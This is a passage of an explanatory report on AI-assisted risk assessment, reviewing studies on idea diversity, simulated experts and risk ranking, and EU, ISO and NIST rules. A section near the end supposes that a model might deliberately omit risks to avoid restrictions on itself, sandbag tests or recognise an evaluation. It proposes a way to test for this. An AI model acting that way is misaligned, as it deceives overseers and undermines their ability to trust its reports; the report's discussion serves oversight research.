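The two sheets also differed in style. The practitioners' sheet included fragments such as "Possibilities of scams", while the network's consisted of full sentences such as "Staff may fear losing jobs if emotional support becomes automated". The second example gives a cause and the people affected, so it is easier to work out what happens next. Rewriting both sheets in the same style would show how much of the advantage came from the wording.

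Copying probably explains some of the results but not all of them. The AI-written list had more entries about technical failures, and only teams that read it wrote about such failures. But those teams also named more socioeconomic harms, even though the list had fewer entries under the heading for systemic impact.

The experiment compared two starting lists and had no group that started from an empty wheel, so it can't show whether reading a list is better than reading none. Both lists could have helped, or both could have limited the teams, with the practitioners' list limiting them more. Nobody rated the quality of the teams' risks, so some of the additional ones may have been weak.

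Zhou and colleagues also list their study's limits. They tested one product with one kind of user, and no clinicians or social workers took part. Simulated stakeholders may caricature the people they represent. The researchers therefore say the system should prepare people for a workshop, and that nobody should submit its output to a regulator as evidence of what affected people think.

### Longer lists that resemble one another

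A list can help each team that reads it and still reduce the number of different risks the teams name overall. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, found this pattern in creative tasks when they reanalysed experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung. Lee and Chung had randomly assigned people to work with or without ChatGPT on tasks such as thinking of a gift and finding new uses for household items. Each person submitted one idea, and outside raters judged the ideas from ChatGPT users more creative on average. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reproduced the main results from the experiments.

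Meincke and colleagues compared how varied people's ideas were with and without ChatGPT. In 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments, the ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less varied. The comparisons aren't independent, because many of them must have used the same ideas. The effect was sometimes very large. When people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, only 6% of the ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, while all of the ideas from people without it were, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

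The experiments used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and participants often gave it similar instructions. Asking each person for one idea probably also exaggerates the problem, since many people may have submitted the model's most likely answer, while someone who needs 20 risks has to include less likely ones.

The following invented figures show how the same starting list could affect ten teams that assess similar products:

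| | No starting list | Same starting list |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious risks that every team names | 5 | 5 |
| Further risks that every team takes from the list | 0 | 12 |
| Risks that only one team names | 10 | 4 |
| Length of each team's list | 15 | 21 |
| Different risks from all ten teams | 105 | 57 |

Each team's own list would grow by 40%, so each would be right to think that the starting list had helped. Yet the ten teams together would name little more than half as many different risks as before. Zhou and colleagues report how many risks teams wrote and in which categories, but not how similar the teams' lists were, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. They could check by comparing the six teams' lists. A list written by people could have the same effect if everyone read it.

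Newer research suggests that the loss of variety is common but not inevitable. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, by Meincke, Nave, Terwiesch and others, analysed data from three other studies. AI-generated ideas were less varied in all of them, though the difference ranged from small to very large. More recent models produced more varied ideas, but these were still less varied than people's. Combining ideas from different companies' models, or giving a model many roles to play, brought variety almost to the human level.

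Deng and colleagues combined two methods to get a model to produce more varied ideas than people did. They argue that each person knows a different part of the world, whereas every new session with a model draws on the same pooled knowledge. For example, a birdwatcher asked for fitness products might suggest a hiking app based on bird migration, which few other people would think of. The researchers therefore had the model answer as randomly chosen ordinary people, which made the sessions differ more from one another but made each session more repetitive. To correct that, they asked the model to draft short titles, revise them to be more different, and only then write out the ideas. They repeated the result with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

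The snowballed roles in the network work in a similar way, and may be why its list was broad. But even if the list is broad, teams that all read the same 20 entries may still think alike. Giving each team a different random selection from the network's output would take almost no effort and might avoid much of the problem.

### From inventing harms to reviewing them

*AHA!*, an earlier system (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), had people and a model complete the same sentences separately, then pooled the answers, so people did not start from a model's list. The study covered five AI uses: hiring, loan applications, disease diagnosis, content moderation and the monitoring of employees' messages.

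For each use, the researchers made a grid with the affected groups as rows and 16 kinds of AI error as columns. For example, the errors differed in whether the system wrongly flagged something or missed it, and whether it did so once or repeatedly. Each cell held a short scenario, such as one in which the system rejects a qualified applicant, and ended with "you may be harmed because". Three paid online workers completed each scenario, and GPT-3 completed it three times. Of the 4,113 answers, 7% made no sense or described no harm.

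People and GPT-3 found about the same number of kinds of harm, but the kinds differed. For loan applications, people named an average of 9.0 kinds per affected group, GPT-3 named 10.3, and the pooled list had 13.7. Across the five uses, the pooled lists contained 22% to 36% more kinds of harm than whichever source found more. Some of that gain comes from the pooled lists having twice as many answers. A fairer test would compare each pooled list with six answers from people alone or from GPT-3 alone.

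People named more legal and reputational harms, while GPT-3 named more harms to well-being and more cases of a service working badly. These differences don't match the newer studies, where legal risks were more typical of the model in both the workshops and the agent study.

In some of the experiment's scenarios, the researchers replaced the open ending with a specific one, such as "you may experience financial strain because". This significantly changed the mix of harms in all five uses, shifting the answers towards the harm named in the sentence. A starting list that names certain harms could steer a team in the same way.

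Buçinca and colleagues then interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI. Each specialist brainstormed alone before seeing the pooled list, and all nine found sensible harms on it that they thought they would have missed. One hadn't considered the stress on human content moderators, for instance. But some worried that such a system replaces thinking up harms with reviewing them. The experiments produced about 820 answers per AI use. At 20 seconds each, reading them once would take four and a half hours, not counting discussion.

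Reviewing a list and writing one also require different skills. A reviewer has to recognise that an entry is vague, far-fetched or a duplicate, but may get little practice at noticing what is missing. One specialist wanted product teams to "learn to flex this muscle" by thinking through the harms themselves. Others thought a ready-made list would help untrained teams get started. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using their system mainly as a second check, after people have tried on their own.

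### When to bring in the model

The workshop teams that Govers and colleagues observed mostly turned to their AI assistant when they were stuck or short of time. One participant said the assistant helped fill gaps near the end and see whether the team had missed anything. Another worried about its influence, saying "maybe we would come with different ideas".

Using the AI late also has a drawback. One participant said that team members under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said". This is one person's impression, but it matters for the researchers' advice that the AI should offer only hints early on, help to group notes in the middle, and propose complete ideas towards the end. Teams that follow this advice would get most of the AI's ideas when they have the least time to question them, unless they reserve time for a review.

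The teams chose when to ask the AI, so the workshops can't show which order works best. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of order with 60 people who had to find arguments for a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half first had to write at least three ideas of their own. The first group wrote fewer ideas, and those ideas were closer to the model's. They also took less credit for them.

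The experiment's design partly explains this result. The people who started alone had written at least three ideas before they saw any of the model's, so their lists were almost bound to resemble the model's less. They also spent longer on the task, about 12 minutes compared with 10, which could explain why their lists were longer. The experiment is still good evidence that starting with AI can replace ideas people would otherwise have had.

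Using AI can make ideas less varied even when people write their own first. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote an idea and then refined it with a model. The refined ideas were less varied than the originals when the model made suggestions or led the exchange, but not when the person led and the model asked questions. A team that has finished its own list may therefore be better off asking the model for questions than for rewritten risks.

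People may also contribute less when a model is available. In *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025), 75 people brainstormed either alone or with a model that supplied ideas on request. Together, a person and the model produced more and better ideas than a person alone, but the people's own ideas didn't improve, and there may have been fewer of them. The paper discusses this as possible "smart loafing", in which people save effort because a capable partner can do the work. That is reasonable if the model covers what people leave out, but it is a problem for risk lists if people stop before they reach the specific, local harms that models tend to miss.

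Writing separate lists and merging them later avoids this, because neither list can influence the other until both are finished. It also shows which risks appear only in the people's list or only in the model's, which a jointly written list can't show. But the team then has to remove duplicates and review a longer list, and it can't build on the model's ideas unless it meets again after the merge.

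People can also divide the work with a model by type of question. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, one of the best ways to increase variety was to have people identify unmet needs and let the AI propose solutions. For a risk list, people might name who could be harmed and in what situation, and the model could suggest how, though no one seems to have tested this.

For a team with enough time, the evidence favours writing separate lists, merging them, and then holding another round of discussion. A team with no experience of risk assessment may still do better with a starting list than with an empty page. None of these experiments compared all the orders on the same product, so this is a judgement based on different tasks. A modest change to the experiment with 11 teams would help to test it. Some new teams could start with an empty wheel and receive the network's list halfway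 through. The first half would provide the no-list comparison that the experiment lacked, and the second half would show what the list adds once people have had their own ideas.

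## What a one-sided list does to a risk assessment

A team uses its risk list to rate and rank the risks, decide what to test and choose safeguards. A list that leans towards one kind of harm therefore affects where the team looks for evidence and what it fixes. Neither Govers and colleagues nor Fröhling and colleagues followed their lists through to a finished product. Much of what follows is therefore reasoning about what each kind of risk requires.

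### From a list to tests and safeguards

Suppose two teams assess the same companion chatbot, and one lists only capability risks, such as recommending a dangerous dose. The developer can test for that risk by asking it several hundred questions about medicines and having pharmacists check the answers. If too many are wrong, the developer can retrain the model, filter its answers or make it refuse such questions, then repeat the test.

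The other team lists only systemic risks, such as cuts to public counselling as officials come to rely on chatbots. Test questions can't show whether that will happen, so the team would have to follow counselling budgets and waiting times for years. It might also set limits in advance, such as barring health services from offering the chatbot in place of a counsellor.

| | Only capability risks listed | Only systemic risks listed |
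|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Model tests before release | Surveys, public statistics and incident reports after release |
| Typical safeguards | Retraining, filters, refusals | Monitoring, policy, limits on deployment |
| Who has to act | The developer | The developer, its customers and public bodies |
| Time until results | Days or weeks | Months or years |
| Example of a harm left unguarded | A user drops his friends, although every reply he gets is correct | A user gets a dangerous answer tonight |

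Fixing the capability risks could make an unlisted problem worse. If the chatbot's medical answers improve, users have more reason to ask it instead of a doctor.

The usual safety procedure at AI companies suits capability risks better than other kinds of risk. The company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, tests whether a model exceeds it, and adds safeguards if it does. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), who describe this procedure in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that it doesn't measure the risk itself, because the harm also depends on who misuses the model and against whom. It is hard to say what the threshold would be for a risk such as a shrinking counselling service.

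### How ranking can remove risks

Ranking doesn't correct an unbalanced list. Suppose a list has 40 capability risks and five systemic ones, and the team can deal with only the ten that score highest. If raters score both kinds equally highly, an average of 10 × 5 / 45 = 1.1 of those ten will be systemic, and there is a 27% chance that none will be. Near-duplicates make this worse, since five versions of "gives wrong medical advice" could take up half of the ten places.

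Raters may also give lower scores to risks further from the product. Govers and colleagues report average scores for each ring of the Futures Wheel. Multiplying average probability by average severity gives a rough version of the score many organisations use to rank risks.

| Product and ring | Risks | Probability (1–7) | Severity (1–5) | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, first-order | 33 | 4.51 | 3.40 | 15.3 |
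| Chatbot, second-order | 50 | 4.48 | 3.44 | 15.4 |
| Chatbot, third-order | 28 | 4.34 | 3.46 | 15.0 |
| Kidney system, first-order | 14 | 5.09 | 3.95 | 20.1 |
| Kidney system, second-order | 14 | 4.99 | 3.88 | 19.4 |
| Kidney system, third-order | 6 | 4.13 | 3.52 | 14.5 |

For the chatbot, risks in the three rings scored almost the same. Raters thought the third-order risks were slightly less likely but slightly more severe, and the two differences almost cancelled out. For the kidney system, third-order risks scored 28% lower than first-order ones. But there were only six third-order risks, and the gap is about twice its standard error, so chance could explain part of it.

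A cut-off can turn a gap like this into the loss of almost all the risks in the lower-scoring group. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 4 around these averages and the team deals only with risks that score at least 20 (both numbers are invented). About half of the kidney system's first-order risks would pass, but fewer than one in ten of its third-order risks. For the chatbot, 12% of first-order risks and 11% of third-order risks would pass. The scores are also crude, since a probability rating of 6 doesn't mean a risk is twice as likely as one rated 3, and a third-order risk isn't necessarily systemic.

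The loss is clearer in the mitigations than in the ratings. Govers and colleagues asked teams using the wheel to propose a mitigation for every risk. For the chatbot, teams wrote 53 mitigations for 33 first-order risks, or 1.6 each, but only 26 for 50 second-order risks and 19 for 28 third-order ones. The kidney teams wrote 1.4 per first-order risk and 0.7 per third-order risk. Teams may have started in the middle of the wheel and run out of time, or written one mitigation that covered several outer risks. Difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, because raters thought the chatbot's third-order mitigations would work about as well as its first-order ones (3.52 against 3.41 out of 5). These numbers come from only six teams, four for the chatbot and two for the kidney system.

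### Bias against distant harms, or reasonable doubt

A low score for a third-order risk can be correct. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 34% chance, although the final effect might also come about in some other way. Raters who reasoned like this would have marked third-order risks down much further than the chatbot raters did.

Raters' plausibility scores fell more clearly than their probability scores. The drop was especially clear for the kidney system, where the average plausibility score fell from 3.79 for first-order risks to 2.72 for third-order ones. Raters judged plausibility by whether the risk could arise from the described use of AI. A longer causal chain makes that harder to believe, so a lower plausibility score is not a sign of prejudice.

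The probability question left more room for bias because it gave no time period. A harm with a 3% chance of happening each year has a 46% chance of happening within 20 years, so someone who pictures the next year or two will give it a lower score than someone who pictures the next generation. If raters tend to think of the near future, this will lower the scores of slow harms the most.

On balance, the workshop scores look more like reasonable doubt than bias. The chatbot scores hardly fall, and the kidney system's six third-order risks came from teams without transplant specialists, so some may have been weak ideas. In a better test, raters would estimate the probability of each link in a chain over a stated period, and also give a single estimate for the whole chain. Researchers would then multiply the link estimates and compare the product with the overall estimate. A much lower overall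 estimate would point to a bias against distant risks, while a higher one would suggest that raters find long stories too convincing.

### When models estimate the risks

Some researchers want models to estimate risks as well as list them. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, they want this because experts are scarce and expensive, and few know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. Some participants at the workshop were wary because the method is new and has little empirical support.

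Murray and colleagues compared simulated and human experts on one risk, criminals' use of AI in ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The researchers calculated the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack.

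Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change as attackers gained access to more capable AI. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, simulate five specialists with different backgrounds.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together makes such differences much larger. If a model's estimate of each of the three quantities were half the human figure, its total would be an eighth of the human total. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

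Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, because the questions were about attacks using AI that mostly didn't exist yet. Both groups made odd mistakes. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI starting value, apparently without noticing. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although they had been told it could solve all the easier ones too.

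The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges, which can lower the expected damage even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an attack most likely costs $2 million, but could cost anything from $1 million to $20 million, the average is $4.8 million. If the highest figure is only $3 million, the average drops to $2 million. When a harm is usually small but occasionally enormous, cutting off the top of the range removes much of the reason to worry about it. Murray and colleagues think this effect helped produce a strange result in two of their nine scenarios, where giving attackers the AI of the time appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts had also reasoned that AI tools might get in a skilled attacker's way.

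Models' estimates don't differ from people's in a consistent direction, so adding a fixed correction wouldn't work. In the radiotherapy study by Nair and colleagues, models' risk scores were about three times as high as the experts'. Kauk found that the models' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was higher than the researchers', but the models' mean was lower. In both Kauk's study and the ransomware study, the models' answers varied less than people's, so a team that relies on models will probably see too little disagreement.

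Murray and colleagues collected full human estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware one. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed requirements of the rules considered here. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 of these companies. The chapter applies to models, not to products built on them, so it would not normally cover a small company that makes a companion chatbot with someone else's model.

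The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a provider complies with the AI Act, according to the objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Act is binding, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from these providers, run its own evaluations and request corrections, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

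Under the Code, a provider draws up a list of risks that could be systemic, starting from broad types of risk and using information about its own model, similar models and past incidents. It then works out which of them its model actually poses. Whatever the result, it must also include four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
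- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

A careless AI-written list therefore can't cause a provider to leave out any of these four risks. Whether the provider finds other risks depends on how well it searches. The Code suggests incident databases, expert panels and consultations with laypeople, among other methods, but lets the provider choose whichever suit the risk.

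The Code's measures on identifying and analysing risks don't mention AI-written lists. The closest requirement is that a provider must submit a report before releasing a model, and the report must describe the model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. A provider that used its model to list a successor's risks would arguably have to disclose this, but the Code doesn't say so explicitly.

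The Code's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable also favour risks linked to capabilities. Providers normally have to set measurable levels of risk, defined by what the model can do. They may use other criteria only for a risk that such levels don't suit and that isn't one of the four on the fixed list.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace this focus to the AI Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They argue that weaker models can also cause discrimination or spread false information on a large scale if enough institutions use them. If they are right, a provider could follow the legal definition carefully and still miss harms that build up from wide use.

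### What ISO/IEC 42005 and the NIST framework add

*AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, first edition May 2025) is an international standard that covers a wider range of organisations, with guidance for anyone who develops or uses AI systems. It includes sections on the people a system affects, benefits and harms, and failures and foreseeable misuse. It also has an annex that classifies harms and a template for the assessment.

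The standard's introduction mentions environmental harm and job losses as concerns. A team that took these concerns seriously would have a reason to look for electronic waste, which every list in the Futures Wheel study missed. The standard's table of contents has no heading on assessments written by AI, although a clause under another heading could cover them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Govers and colleagues call it widely adopted and say that teams use it to structure workshop results and track mitigations. Version 1.0 also tells organisations to document risks that they can't or won't measure. Without that instruction, a team might drop a systemic risk, such as the counselling example, because it had no test for it.

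### When many organisations use the same model

One company's incomplete list is mainly a problem for that company and its users. If a whole industry uses the same model to write its lists, every company may miss the same risk.

If five companies each have a 30% chance of missing a particular risk and their lists are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five use the same list, the chance is 30%. On average, 1.5 companies miss the risk in both cases, so scoring each list separately would show no difference.

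Real lists would fall between these extremes, because a model's lists vary from run to run but keep much the same mix of subjects. Switching to another company's model would help with some individual risks, but perhaps not with a subject that all the models neglect, such as the environment.

Hacker and colleagues describe a similar danger in products. When hundreds of applications depend on one model, its errors can spread to hiring, lending and other fields at the same time. They also warn that different models trained on similar data can fail together. They are writing about the systems themselves, but the same reasoning applies to risk assessments.

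Shared omissions are also harder to notice. An industry body that compares five similar lists may take their agreement as a sign that nothing is missing. A regulator could make the same mistake by checking a company's list with the model that wrote it.

People can create this problem without AI. If every provider works from the same official list of risks, they will all tend to overlook whatever its writers overlooked. The Code's open-ended search for further risks is meant to prevent this, but it will work less well if every provider uses the same model for it.

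### When a model lists the risks of AI

A model that lists the risks of an AI product may be describing a system built on itself. It usually has little information about its own record, because its training text was mostly written before its release. The developer can provide some of the missing information by supplying test results and incident reports.

A more serious worry is that a model might leave out risks on purpose, for instance to avoid restrictions on itself. The Code already requires evaluators to guard against deception during tests, including sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Omissions from a risk list could be even harder to detect, because evaluators can check test results against correct answers, but nobody has a complete list of an AI system's risks.

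None of the comparisons between human and AI-written lists tested for this. Kauk's results are slightly reassuring, since the models mostly chose losing control of AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. They clearly don't avoid the subject when asked about it directly. But that question was about AI in general, and losing control was one of four options they were given.

Researchers could test this by describing the same product to a model many times, saying in some runs that the product uses that model and in others that it uses a competitor's. If the model regularly left out certain risks when told the product used it, developers would have a reason to distrust it for this task. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that they could trust it, because a capable model might recognise the test.

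### Practices that help

Experiments support some ways to reduce these problems. Others are based on judgement, and no study has compared assessments with and without them.

| Practice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Have people finish a list before they see the model's | Evidence: the experiment by Qin and colleagues, on a different task |
| Ask specialists what is missing | Evidence: the specialists' additions in the Futures Wheel study |
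| Check a model's estimates against human ones, especially for quantities | Evidence: the ransomware comparison, which covered one scenario |
| Record the source of every entry | Judgement |
| Rank capability, interaction and systemic risks separately | Judgement, supported by the arithmetic of long lists |
| State a time period for every probability | Judgement |
| Keep rejected and unmeasured risks on file, with the reason | Judgement, in line with the NIST framework |
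| Make one person responsible for looking for gaps | Judgement |

The last of these would fit into the Code's existing structure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A provider could make the search for missing risks part of assurance, so the people who wrote the list aren't the only ones who check it.

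Recording each entry's source takes little work. For an AI-written entry, the record should include the model, its version and the exact instruction, because the instruction can change the kind of risk a model lists. If a person rewrites a model's suggestion, the record should include that too. Raters shouldn't see any of this until they have finished scoring.

Such a record would also help outsiders. Martino Lena argues that providers make important safety choices, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as choices. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Letting a model write the first list is the same kind of choice.

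A year after release, the company can also use the record to compare the incidents that have occurred with the original list and see whether people, the model, both or neither had named each one. This check will mostly miss slow harms, so the company should repeat it for as long as the product is in use.
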